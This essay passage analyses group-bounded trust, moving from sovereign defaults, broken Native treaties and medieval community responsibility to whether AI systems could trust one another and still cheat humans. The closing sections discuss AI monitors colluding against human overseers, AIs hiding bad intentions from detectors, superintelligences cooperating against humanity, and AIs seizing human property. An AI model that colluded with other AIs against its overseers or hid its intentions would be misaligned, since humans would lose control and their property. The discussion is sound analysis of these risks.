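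The same data look different country by country. Nearly 70 per cent of countries either committed both kinds of breach at some time or committed neither. Tomz and Wright estimate that so strong a pattern would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, and they suggest that some governments are willing to take foreigners' money in any form while others are not. That would fit the idea of types, but there are more ordinary explanations. One is that several of the countries that committed neither, such as Estonia and Georgia, were part of the Soviet Union for much of the period and so had less time to commit either.

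The victims in both kinds of breach were foreign investors, so even a perfect match between defaults and seizures would show only that one group of outsiders can learn from the treatment of another. Measuring the effect on insiders' trust would require knowing whether a government's own citizens became less willing to lend to it or to invest at home.

### Broken treaties with Native nations

The United States openly broke treaties with Native nations more than once, which should make a good test of whether cheating outsiders costs trust among insiders. If the government's reputation was general, American investors should have trusted its promises less afterwards, and foreign lenders should have been more reluctant to lend or asked for higher interest. If its reputation was partial, only other Native nations would have become warier.

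Guive's claim that the Cherokee removal made other tribes warier is plausible, though he gives no example of a negotiation that failed because of it. He explains that Thomas Jefferson's policy had been to persuade the tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. He counts the Cherokees among the tribes for whom this worked well. When Jackson's government took their land anyway, other tribes could see that doing what the government asked had not protected the Cherokees.

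But this reaction would not show that the government had a general reputation. Guive attributes the removal to racist ideology and to the government's lack of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Those dangers also threatened other tribes with good land, but not a white merchant in Boston. The government also had no obvious reason to value another tribe's treaty more than the one it had broken, so both of Downs and Jones's conditions held for the tribes.

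Guive's explanation is hard to reconcile with his larger argument that taking one group's property makes everyone else fear for their own. If white Americans knew that the government broke its word to Native nations for reasons that did not apply to whites, they had little reason to expect the same treatment. They were in much the same position as insiders in a group where most members are honest only with each other.

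Downs and Jones mention one indirect piece of evidence about foreign lenders, a study by the economist William English of debts that American states owed in the 1840s, the decade after the Cherokee removal. Foreign creditors could not get help from the federal courts, yet states agreed to repay them, which English attributes largely to the states' concern for their reputation. The states would have had little to gain by repaying if lenders had already decided that Americans break their word, so they seem to have expected lenders to judge them by how they treated lenders. This is weak evidence about the treaties, however, because the federal government, not the states, had broken them.

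Guive offers no evidence about American investors. Such evidence could come from the interest rates Americans charged the federal government before and after it broke a treaty, or from the prices they paid for land held under federal title. Land prices would be hard to interpret, because each removal also opened land to settlers. A buyer who trusted the government less might still have paid more for a farm if the broken treaty had allowed a town to be built next to it.

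## Collective reprisals and boycotts by outsiders

Insiders may go on trusting a trader who cheats strangers, but the strangers can still try to hold the whole group responsible. In 1238 Beatrice asked a court in Florence for the right to retaliate against the whole town of Pisa, claiming that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. The Pisan authorities refused to pay, and the court granted her request. A Pisan merchant could now lose the goods he had in Florence, even if he had never met Ubaldo's heirs.

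Community responsibility is the practice of holding all members of a community liable for one member's debt or fraud. In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part four of his 2006 book, Greif argues that this practice allowed strangers from different towns to lend to one another. Merchant guilds protected merchants abroad by boycotting rulers who robbed them, and like community responsibility, this did not require the offender's community to care about the victim.

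### From an unpaid debt to a halt in trade

Suppose a Pisan merchant borrows money from a Florentine and goes home without repaying it. Boerner and Ritschl (2008), in *The Economic History of Sovereignty*, report that town statutes all over Europe required the lender to sue first in the debtor's own town. If the Pisan court made the debtor pay, the dispute ended there, and most disputes ended early.

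If a court in Pisa failed to make a Pisan borrower repay a Florentine lender, the lender could go to his own court in Florence. He had to bring evidence of the debt and of his failed attempt to recover it in Pisa. The contract was good evidence, because a borrower normally took it back when he paid. If the Florentine judges believed the lender, they could let him recover his money from the goods of any Pisan in the city. Other Pisans then stayed away, and trade between the two towns stopped until the Florentines suspended the reprisals.

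Towns tried to recover the cost from the man who had caused it. If a merchant had cheated someone from another town and would not pay, the Florentine authorities could sell his property and banish him. The charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272) required a defaulter to compensate any townsman who had lost goods because of him, or face confiscation and expulsion. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor out of town funds and then claimed double from the debtor.

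A townsman who had lost his cloth because of another man's debt wanted the debtor punished, whatever he thought of foreigners. The community of 200 traders described earlier could protect its reputation by concealing a fraud, but concealment did not work here because the victim took the complaint to court himself.

### Why a biased court would make its own merchant pay

In Greif's model, each court cares only about the income of its own town's living members. He argues that this bias leads a court to treat strangers justly if the town has enough trade to lose.

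Suppose that 40 Pisans trade in Florence and each earns 1 a year from it. Each trades for ten years, and every year four merchants start and four retire. Complaining costs the lender 0.5, and investigating the complaint costs each court 0.5. As before, a gain next year is worth 0.8 of the same gain now. To settle the debt, Pisa must send Florence 12, which covers the 11, the lender's cost of complaining and the Florentine court's costs. Including its own costs, the Pisan court spends 12.5.

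If the court refuses, Florentines stop lending to Pisans. The business that the present Pisan merchants would have done in Florence over the rest of their careers is worth about 89 today, so the court pays. It then fines the debtor 12.5, and he ends up worse off than if he had repaid the 11.

Even a merchant on his last voyage has to repay his loan. Threatening to refuse him another loan would have no effect, because he will never ask for one. But his town's court can fine him, and it will, because his younger neighbours want to keep borrowing.

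If Pisans did only a tenth as much business in Florence, refusing to pay would cost them about 9 in future trade, and the court would protect the cheat. If Florence could also seize Pisan goods worth 4, refusing would cost them about 13, and the court would pay. Greif's model therefore predicts that towns need to seize goods only while trade between them is small. The Florentine treaties fit this prediction. Those from the twelfth century include the threat of seizure, but by the early fourteenth century foreign merchants normally had a month to leave with their goods.

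The creditors' court may also be tempted to misuse its power to seize goods. If Florentine lenders earn 0.5 more on each loan to a Pisan than they could otherwise, their future business with Pisa is worth about 44. If the Pisans in Florence had goods worth 60, the court would gain more by taking everything, even though the trade would end. Pisans would foresee this and stay at home. The system therefore works only when lenders value future trade more than the goods they could seize.

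### Proving where a stranger came from

A lender could hold Pisa liable only if he knew the borrower was Pisan. Someone who planned to cheat would lie about his name and his town. Medieval merchants had no reliable identity papers, and most commoners did not have surnames, so an honest borrower also struggled to prove who he was.

A merchant's fellow townsmen knew him and could vouch for him. Merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. At the Champagne fairs, the main international markets of the thirteenth century, communities often had their own lodgings, a scribe and a consul with authority over their members. If a community's scribe wrote the contract, the lender knew that the borrower was a member. Towns had good reason to pay for these arrangements, because nobody would lend to their merchants without them.

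Merchants could also claim or deny membership in a community to avoid liability. In 1275, the court of the St Ives fair in England summoned some merchants from Leicester to answer for a debt owed by Thomas Coventry. They replied that he had never belonged to their community. Shortly afterwards, Coventry came to the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the original plaintiffs for a false accusation that had done him "no small damage". They had no defence, but said the court had no power over them because they were from London, which was exempt from community responsibility.

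### When two courts disagreed

In the example, both courts could find out whether the debtor had paid. In practice, one party might have died, or the contract might be old or vague, so honest judges in the two towns could reach different conclusions. Neither court could simply accept the other's opinion, because Florentines would gain by making false claims if Pisa paid whenever Florence demanded it, and Pisans would gain by denying real debts if Florence accepted every denial. A disagreement therefore had to be costly to both towns, as it was when trade between them stopped.

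The halt in trade had to last only long enough to make lying unprofitable. If the disputed debt is 11 and each town loses 2 for every month without trade, six months are enough. The Florentines did lift reprisals after a time without insisting on full compensation. Greif takes this as evidence that they used reprisals to keep claims honest rather than to take revenge. A treaty of 1214 between Pisa and Florence provided for retaliation if the judges could not settle a dispute.

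These halts were common. Greif counts 36 cases of dispute, seizure or halted trade in Florence alone from 1280 to 1298, involving as many as 25 other cities. Reprisals also hurt people who had nothing to do with trade. Students asked the authorities in Bologna for immunity from seizure as early as 1155, and students in Florence did the same in 1171.

Greif finds no evidence that merchants used the community responsibility system against dishonest agents. A court can check whether someone has repaid a debt much more easily than whether an agent in Palermo could have got a better price for pepper. Community responsibility therefore did not protect outsiders from cheating by agents, which was the kind of cheating the Maghribi coalition existed to prevent.

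### Why the system declined

Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, argues that community responsibility contributed to its own decline in the late thirteenth century. It encouraged trade, which made towns larger and more numerous, so merchants found it harder to know which town a person belonged to. People who lived just outside English towns could pose as townsmen, cheat a foreigner and leave the town court's jurisdiction. In Italy, debtors fled their home towns to avoid punishment. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least twelve treaties with other towns that allowed each side to detain the other's fugitives.

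Rich merchants also turned against the system, because they could borrow on their own reputations and had the most goods abroad to lose. Such merchants gained control of Florence in the second half of the thirteenth century. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most towns in Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish community responsibility. The agreement did little for a poorer merchant unknown abroad, because his town's liability had been his only way to get credit from strangers.

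Some of the evidence for the decline is weak. Greif points out that English merchants registered 43 times as many debts with the royal chancery in 1271 as in 1257, which suggests that they no longer trusted the older system, but they registered only one debt in 1257 and still only four in 1269. He also counts at least 36 grants of the right to seize goods in Florence between 1302 and 1314, but admits that he cannot tell whether disputes had been rarer before.

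The English crown abolished community responsibility for debts in 1275. Eight years later, it acknowledged in a new statute that merchants had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover debts. It slowly built up courts that held debtors individually liable. Meanwhile, community responsibility continued in practice, appearing in 59 of the 139 letters that the mayor of London sent about economic matters in 1324–33, and still in 55 of 159 in 1360–70.

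### What Boerner, Ritschl and Ogilvie dispute

Boerner and Ritschl (2011), in *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching*, agree with Greif that the system supported credit but argue that it was short-lived only in places such as England. In Germany and Italy, they argue, it persisted and developed into an elaborate network of trade treaties. In their 2008 paper, they say that its basic features lasted into the seventeenth and even the eighteenth century in much of Europe. This makes it harder to believe that the growth of trade was enough to destroy the system. Greif partly anticipates this point. He reports that Germans still used the system widely in the fifteenth century, which he attributes to the lack of a central ruler who could replace it.

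Twelfth-century sources usually mention collective reprisals as an obstacle to trade, and merchants avoided places known for violent seizures. Town charters and treaties gradually brought reprisals under control.

Boerner and Ritschl also argue that shared liability encouraged merchants to take too many risks. Suppose a merchant with no property borrows 10, owes 11, and puts the money into a venture that returns 16 half the time and nothing otherwise. The venture returns 8 on average, 3 less than the debt. But the merchant gains 5 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because his town has to pay. This cannot happen in Greif's model, which leaves out bankruptcy. Boerner and Ritschl think business partnerships whose members watched one another closely developed partly to solve this problem. The foreign lender had less reason to ask what the merchant planned to do with the money, because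 he would be repaid whether or not the venture succeeded.

Sheilagh Ogilvie disputes the importance of this arrangement. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, examine the fairs, which Greif treats as a leading example. They find that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts and appointed wardens who judged disputes at the fairs. Foreign merchants could also go to town or church courts, and some did. The counts earned a large income from the fairs and had few local merchants to favour, so they had good reason to treat everyone fairly. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, argue more generally that private arrangements have never replaced public ones in making markets work.

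This is a strong objection to the idea that merchants at the fairs managed without a state. But Greif's system also depended on courts that could fine people and seize their goods. The counts made collective threats too. In 1242–3, after some Piacenzans had kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. In 1221 he promised to ban all merchants from Flanders and Hainaut if their countess did not repay a loan. Collective reprisals seem to have supplemented the public courts by putting pressure on people the courts could not reach.

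The fairs declined quickly. The annual tax income from five of them fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Ogilvie, in *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, blames rulers who began to favour privileged groups instead of serving everyone. Greif mentions that in 1326 the French king concluded that putting royal officials in charge had harmed trade, and restored community responsibility at the fairs. In both accounts the crown did damage, by favouring privileged groups in Ogilvie's and by replacing community responsibility with royal officials in Greif's.

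### Why a ruler could afford to rob one merchant

A foreign merchant needed protection from rulers as well as from other traders. In or shortly before 1241, English merchants in the port of Boston beat and robbed a group of Flemings after one of them accused an Englishman of not repaying a loan. Edward I acknowledged in 1283 that such insecurity kept merchants away from England. But a ruler who promised to protect foreigners could later save money by leaving them unprotected, or take their goods.

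Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds made these promises credible. Greif restates their model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, chapter 4 of his 2006 book. In the model, each additional merchant adds less to a city's trade than the one before. When trade is at its efficient volume, where its total value is highest, the last merchant adds almost nothing, because the others can supply nearly everything he would have brought.

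Suppose a city reaches this point with 1,000 foreign merchants, who do 100,000 worth of business a season. With *x* merchants, the total is 200*x* − 0.1*x*². The ruler takes a tenth of this business in tax and spends half of the tax on protecting the merchants, so he saves 5 by leaving one of them unprotected. The table shows what he loses in future seasons, which together are worth four times the next season, as in the original example.

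| Who stays away for good | Trade lost each season | Future profit the ruler loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The victim and nine friends | 10 | 2 |
| 100 merchants | 1,000 | 200 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 100,000 | 20,000 |

The victim brings in as much business as any other merchant, but his departure barely reduces the ruler's profit. Even if nine friends leave with him, the ruler saves more than he loses. If everyone leaves, the ruler loses far more than the 5,000 he could save by protecting none of them. He then has to weigh the cost of protection against his average profit per merchant, instead of the tiny profit from the last one.

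### Why a boycott has to be enforceable

A guild could tell merchants everywhere that a ruler had robbed one of them, and announce a boycott. In one version of the model, the announcement alone keeps merchants away. They expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes during the boycott, and he would do so because he expects nobody to return however he treats them. Greif finds this implausible, since a ruler short of trade would want to treat well the few merchants who came.

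When only 500 merchants trade with the city, losing one more would cost the ruler about 20 in future profit, while leaving that merchant unprotected would save only 7.5. The ruler therefore protects the merchant, who can safely break the boycott. This holds until about 850 merchants have returned. At that point the boycott costs the ruler about 450, so he can still gain by robbing a hundred merchants at once.

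For this reason, Greif thinks guilds had to be able to punish members who broke a boycott. A local guild usually controlled the profitable retail trade in its own town and could expel members from it. Historians often explain guilds as monopolies that kept prices high, and Greif accepts that they could also shift profits toward their members. But he asks why powerful rulers would help foreigners set up a monopoly. He thinks the rulers also gained, because merchants who felt safe brought more trade.

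Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, rework the model with a different boycott strategy for the guild. They conclude that guilds needed the power to restrict their membership but not the power to force members to keep to a boycott.

### The German boycott of Bruges

German merchants in Bruges had a local association called a Kontor. The city granted the merchants extensive privileges in 1252 but repeatedly violated them. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and two years later they obtained a new agreement. Bruges kept its word to the Italians and the Spaniards but not to the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the Kontor had power only over Germans who were in Bruges, so it could not stop others from coming during a boycott.

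The German towns gradually gained the power to enforce a boycott. When they boycotted Norway in 1284 over an attack on a German ship, Bremen refused to take part, and the others shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. But around 1350 Bruges refused to compensate them for their losses in Flanders during the war between England and France.

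By then the towns were organising themselves into the league known as the Hansa, and in 1358 it announced another boycott. Any town or merchant that disobeyed faced permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to break the boycott by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Cologne, a Hansa member, refused, but Kampen, a non-member, accepted. In 1360 Bruges gave in and granted the Hansa new privileges, written in great detail so that neither side could reinterpret them later.

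The contrast between 1280 and 1307 supports Greif's view that a boycott works better when merchants can discipline one another. But other things may have changed in those 27 years, and von der Fehr and Harbord could reply that what mattered was who belonged to the group. Kampen's defection shows that a boycott can succeed without complete unity.

A successful boycott may also produce only a promise. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa forbade its citizens to trade there. Four years later the ruler sent ambassadors to promise compensation and better treatment. Genoa gave up its leverage by lifting the ban before he had kept either promise. Its merchants hurried back and were robbed again. Many of them died, and the Genoese lost 200,000 lire.

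### Groups that police their own members

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published a related model, which Greif cites, to explain why most ethnic groups live together peacefully. As in Masuda's model, people cannot easily tell apart the members of the other group. When someone cheats a member of the other group, the victim's group can refuse to cooperate with anyone from the cheat's group. The cheat's group may then do the same, which turns a quarrel between two people into a conflict between two groups.

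Both groups do better if each punishes its own offenders than if they resort to collective reprisals. The victim's group goes on cooperating, trusting the cheat's group to identify and punish him. Suppose two groups do 200 worth of business with each other each month, and one misunderstanding a month looks like cheating. If every misunderstanding stopped all business for a month, the groups would hardly ever trade. If the offender's own group instead made him lose 5, trade would continue and the groups would lose very little.

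In Fearon and Laitin's peaceful arrangement, the victim's group leaves it to the cheat's group to punish the cheat. Outsiders have to trust that this happens, because they often cannot see the punishment, and the leniency of the observers in Papua New Guinea suggests that they sometimes have good reason to doubt it. Under community responsibility, the victim goes to court, and the court can seize the goods of the cheat's neighbours if their town does nothing, so enforcement does not depend on trusting the town to punish the cheat.

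### Why a bad name can outlast the people who earned it

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, also from 1996, the economist Jean Tirole explained how a group can keep a bad name after the people who earned it have gone. Outsiders know only part of each member's past, so they also judge him by how other members have behaved. They cannot easily tell a newcomer who has never cheated from an older member who has cheated without being caught.

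If most merchants in a town cheat foreign lenders for some years, lenders may start to insist on cash from everyone who comes from there. A young merchant from the town cannot prove that he is different, and a few years of honest cash sales will not persuade anyone to lend to him. A clean record therefore gains him little, so he cheats when he gets the chance and proves the lenders right. The next generation inherits the same reputation and has the same reason to confirm it. Tirole showed that a brief campaign against corruption may fail for this reason, because it ends before people benefit from an honest record.

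Collective reprisals are better at keeping a trusted group honest than at reforming one that has already lost everyone's trust. Pisa's court made its merchants pay because Pisans would otherwise have lost business worth 89. If nobody lends to Pisans anyway, the court has no such business to protect, and an outsider can threaten to seize only the goods within his reach.

### What outsiders need in order to retaliate

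To punish a cheat through his group, an outsider must be able to seize or withhold something the group values. Greif challenges an earlier theory of how the Champagne fairs worked by asking what would stop a nearby peasant from taking out one loan and disappearing. Creditors could not hurt him by refusing future business, since he never planned to come back, and he had no town whose merchants they could hold liable.

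The outsider also has to prove that someone wronged him, so that others don't give up their own trade over a false or mistaken complaint. In 1261 merchants from Ghent, Ypres and three other towns agreed to boycott any English wool seller who gave false weight and refused to make amends. Each town appointed a man to judge complaints and try to persuade the seller to put things right before any boycott began.

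The victims then need enough unity to make the threat serious. In the example city of 1,000 merchants, half of them would have to stay away for good before the ruler lost as much as he could save by leaving everyone unprotected for a season. But each merchant gains by going back while the others stay away. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants, and set a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who ignored the ban.

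An outsider could seldom meet these conditions alone. Beatrice could act against Pisa because a Florentine court supported her, and only Florentines could ask that court to seize foreigners' goods. English town charters likewise allowed seizure only in cases that involved local citizens. A passing stranger whose own town was strong and well organised could therefore be quite safe even among people who did not care about him. A stranger without such a town had to hope that a ruler would protect him. Edwards and Ogilvie say the counts of Champagne promised protection to everyone who came to their fairs.

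## Whether AI systems could trust each other and still cheat humans

*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that the good faith of much more capable AIs toward one another would not protect humans, who would be like strangers with no town to defend them. In its example, people who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief, so they keep trading with him. Two AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's possessions without agreeing to respect humans' ownership of most of the Earth, which humans could do little to defend.

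This amounts to saying that the carry-over would be zero. The example works because everyone watching agrees that the hen owns nothing. If the man took eggs that belonged to his neighbour, he would be a thief. He has also never promised the hen anything, whereas an AI that signed a contract with a human and then broke it would have done something much more like cheating another AI. The AIs that saw it would have to decide whether it mattered that the victim was human.

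The hen shows that a double standard is possible, but not that AIs would adopt one. The website gives two further reasons to expect that they would. First, all the AIs would gain from the exception. Second, they could rely on mutual inspection, which means checking another agent's decision process directly instead of relying on its past conduct, so they would not need to watch how an AI treated humans to learn whether it was honest.

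### The dealer who is honest with mechanics

*If Anyone Builds It* puts prices on the example of a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer asks $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay only if more than four in five of the cars for sale work. But if the dealer notices that the buyer cannot tell, he will bring out a broken one. The same dealer sells a mechanic a working car at the same price. Even if the dealer has never cheated a mechanic, that gives the other buyer no reason to trust him.

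In trade with AI systems, humans would be the side that is easily fooled. An AI might sincerely promise to look after them, then become far more capable and decide that the promise had been foolish, much as adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. Humans would therefore have to work out what the AI would become as well as what it intended now. The AI could offer them tools for checking, but they would not know whether the tools worked.

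If humans could tell which AIs would keep their word, they could refuse to release the others, and an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to be trustworthy. Because humans cannot tell, they have to refuse honest AIs along with dishonest ones. The website argues that humans still should not cheat AIs in return, because people owe honest dealing to anything able to make a deal, much as Grotius argued about pirates. It even objects to promising a chatbot $2,000 for a better answer without meaning to pay.

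Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote the book that the website accompanies, had made the main claim in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that the natural outcome of a world with twenty superintelligences that have different goals would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

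He also thinks that humans could not protect themselves by having AIs watch one another. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. The two could conspire even if the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify that commitment, both would gain by betraying the humans.

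### Programs that read each other's code

Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how such verification could succeed between simple programs. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. In the game from the 42-nation experiment, for example, a program would cooperate by passing all 10 units and defect by keeping them. If both cooperate, each ends up with 20, and if both defect, each has 10. If only one cooperates, it has nothing and the other has 30.

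An early solution was a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. This is an extreme form of group-bounded trust, since the group consists of exact copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a trivial change to one program's code, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other.

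A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do. But if the opponent is also simulating the program, neither simulation finishes.

FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If everything provable from these axioms is true, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

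When two FairBots meet, it seems that they might both find a proof and cooperate, or both fail to find one and defect. In fact they always cooperate, for the following reasons:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first will find it and cooperate.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
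4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, applies whenever the axioms prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. In that case, they also prove the statement itself.
5. Step 3 has exactly this form. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds it.

Hume's farmers could not have done this, because neither could see how the other would decide. The two FairBots need no shared history, court or future meetings, and they can even be written in different programming languages. A program on a real computer would have to stop searching at some point, but the result still holds if the search is long enough.

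*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several later programs that also cooperate with themselves. One of them looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if it does.

### Why PrudentBot exploits a trusting partner

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot could have kept its 10 units and still received everything CooperateBot had, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do better. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

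CooperateBot fails the second test because it would cooperate even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot keeps its own units and takes CooperateBot's. FairBot passes because it would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To establish this, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, including that DefectBot cooperates. The same circular reasoning as before then leads FairBot and PrudentBot to cooperate.

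The table shows what the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FairBot | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| PrudentBot | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you have a cold and would normally stay at home. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so in a sense it is cooperating with you. Nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends. But Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

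An AI may defect against a human who cannot read its decision process, because she cannot make her cooperation depend on what it is going to do. In a single encounter, she can only trust it, as CooperateBot would, or refuse, as DefectBot would, and PrudentBot defects against both.

However, the mathematics does not imply that AIs will resemble PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and still achieves mutual cooperation with copies of itself and with PrudentBot. One could write a stricter program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates both with it and with CooperateBot. This program would cooperate with copies of itself and with FairBot, but not with PrudentBot. PrudentBot earns 10 more than FairBot each time it meets CooperateBot, but would earn 10 less each time it met the stricter program. Exploiting CooperateBot would therefore leave PrudentBot worse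 off if it met the stricter program more often than it met CooperateBot.

So carry-over can occur even among programs that inspect one another. But the stricter program gives up 10 whenever it refuses PrudentBot, so a designer who cared only about earnings would not choose it. The observers in Papua New Guinea faced the same difficulty.

### From proofs to neural networks

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their result assumes that programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They also leave open what happens with more than two players. They find it easier to imagine two such agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would face the second kind of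 problem, because they would have to agree on how to divide the world.

Modern AI systems are also a different kind of program, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge number of weights set by training. Nobody knows how to prove much about what such a program will do in the world. If Anyone Builds It does not expect AIs to rely on proofs and treats proof as a stand-in for reasoning in general. If so, whether AIs could trust each other depends on how well one could judge another by studying its weights.

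Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, doubts that it could do so very well, because neural networks are "opaque even to themselves". Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, was more optimistic about inspection. An AI's developers can record what they trained it on and look at each of its artificial neurons, which no one can do with a person.

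AIs will probably become better at inspecting other AIs than humans are now, but they would still face some of the same problems. An AI would need to know that the weights it was shown were the ones actually running. Yudkowsky of MIRI warns that training an AI until a detector finds no bad intentions partly teaches it to hide them. He is writing about human overseers, but an AI would have the same reason to hide bad intentions from another AI's inspection. AIs that make long-term deals with another AI would also have to foresee what it will become, just as humans would.

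*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted to carry out the deal. They could hand over power to it gradually. Guive calls such an enforcer a treaty bot. He objects that one side could hide a back door in it, and that a less sophisticated side might be unable to check the design. The second problem is why humans could not join such a deal, but it would also exclude the weaker AIs.

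The more an AI could lose by being cheated, relative to what an honest deal would earn, the more accurate the inspection has to be. Suppose half of all AIs would cheat. If the loss is twice the gain, the earlier threshold of two-thirds trust applies, and an inspection that is right 70 per cent of the time is good enough. If the loss is twenty times the gain, the inspection has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. AIs could therefore trust inspection for everyday trade and still want to see a long record before making a deal on which their survival depended.

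Inspection matters to humans because the better AIs can inspect each other, the less they need to rely on reputation. An AI that could read another's decision process perfectly would learn nothing new from seeing it cheat a human, though one that inspected poorly might. In the group where half the traders were honest to everyone, a newcomer who cheated an outsider lost 25 per cent of insiders' trust. If insiders had first screened out nine in ten of the opportunists, she would have lost only about 4 per cent. So even fairly good inspection would remove most of the protection that humans might get from AIs judging each other's character by how they treat humans.

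### Guive's case that AIs would fear being next

Guive accepts that AIs will be better than humans at coordinating. He thinks they will still have to predict one another largely from past behaviour, and that this gives them a reason to leave human property alone even if they have no use for humans.

Guive thinks property is a focal point, so anything that makes people doubt that others will respect it threatens every owner. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars, when they could change the constitution to make it legal and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

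He believes that AIs with wages and property would reason the same way. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them, which would be less risky than a revolution. He therefore wants humans to give AIs property rights early, so that AIs come to depend on the same system that protects humans.

Guive's historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. In the AXRP interview he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The country was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of the confiscations. They also come from a case in which a government took property from people whose work it needed. Humans in Guive's future would live off rents and dividends, so if they stopped working because AIs had robbed them, output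 would not noticeably fall.

### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan objected in the AXRP interview that an American in another state is in much the same position as an Alaskan, while an AI that does useful work is in a different position from a human who does none. AIs could therefore agree to protect everyone who was useful and take property from everyone who was not. Such an agreement would protect even the weakest AI with a job.

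Guive replied that the cheating would not stop at humans. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. Better AIs will eventually make A useless, and A will then be living off its savings, as the humans were. A rule that allows robbing those who are no longer useful is therefore bad for anyone who expects to stop being useful and live off savings.

How much this would deter A depends on how soon it expects to be obsolete. Suppose A owns 100, its share of the humans' property would be worth 10, and it believes that robbing them would add 20 percentage points to its chance of losing everything when it becomes obsolete, an expected loss of 20. If A gives a loss 20% less weight for each year it is delayed, that loss is worth 10.2 today if A has three useful years left, so it leaves the humans alone, but only 8.2 if it has four, so it joins in the robbery.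 A more patient AI, which gave a loss 1% less weight for each year of delay, would hold back even with 68 useful years left.

Some AIs might be so capable that they never expected to become obsolete. Guive thinks they would still worry about weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which would make conquest more tempting than it is for humans. Guive answered that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. He added that small, cheap AIs would probably always be best suited to simple, repetitive work, so if the strongest AIs killed them, they would just have to build new ones.

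Guive's reply about obsolescence works well against a line drawn at usefulness, because usefulness is a matter of degree and everyone becomes less useful as others improve. A line drawn at the ability to inspect other minds has the same weakness, since A may one day be unable to understand C. But the AIs could also draw the line between AIs and humans. An obsolete AI is still an AI, so A could help rob the humans without losing its own protection under the rule. The 20 percentage points in the calculation might then be close to zero.

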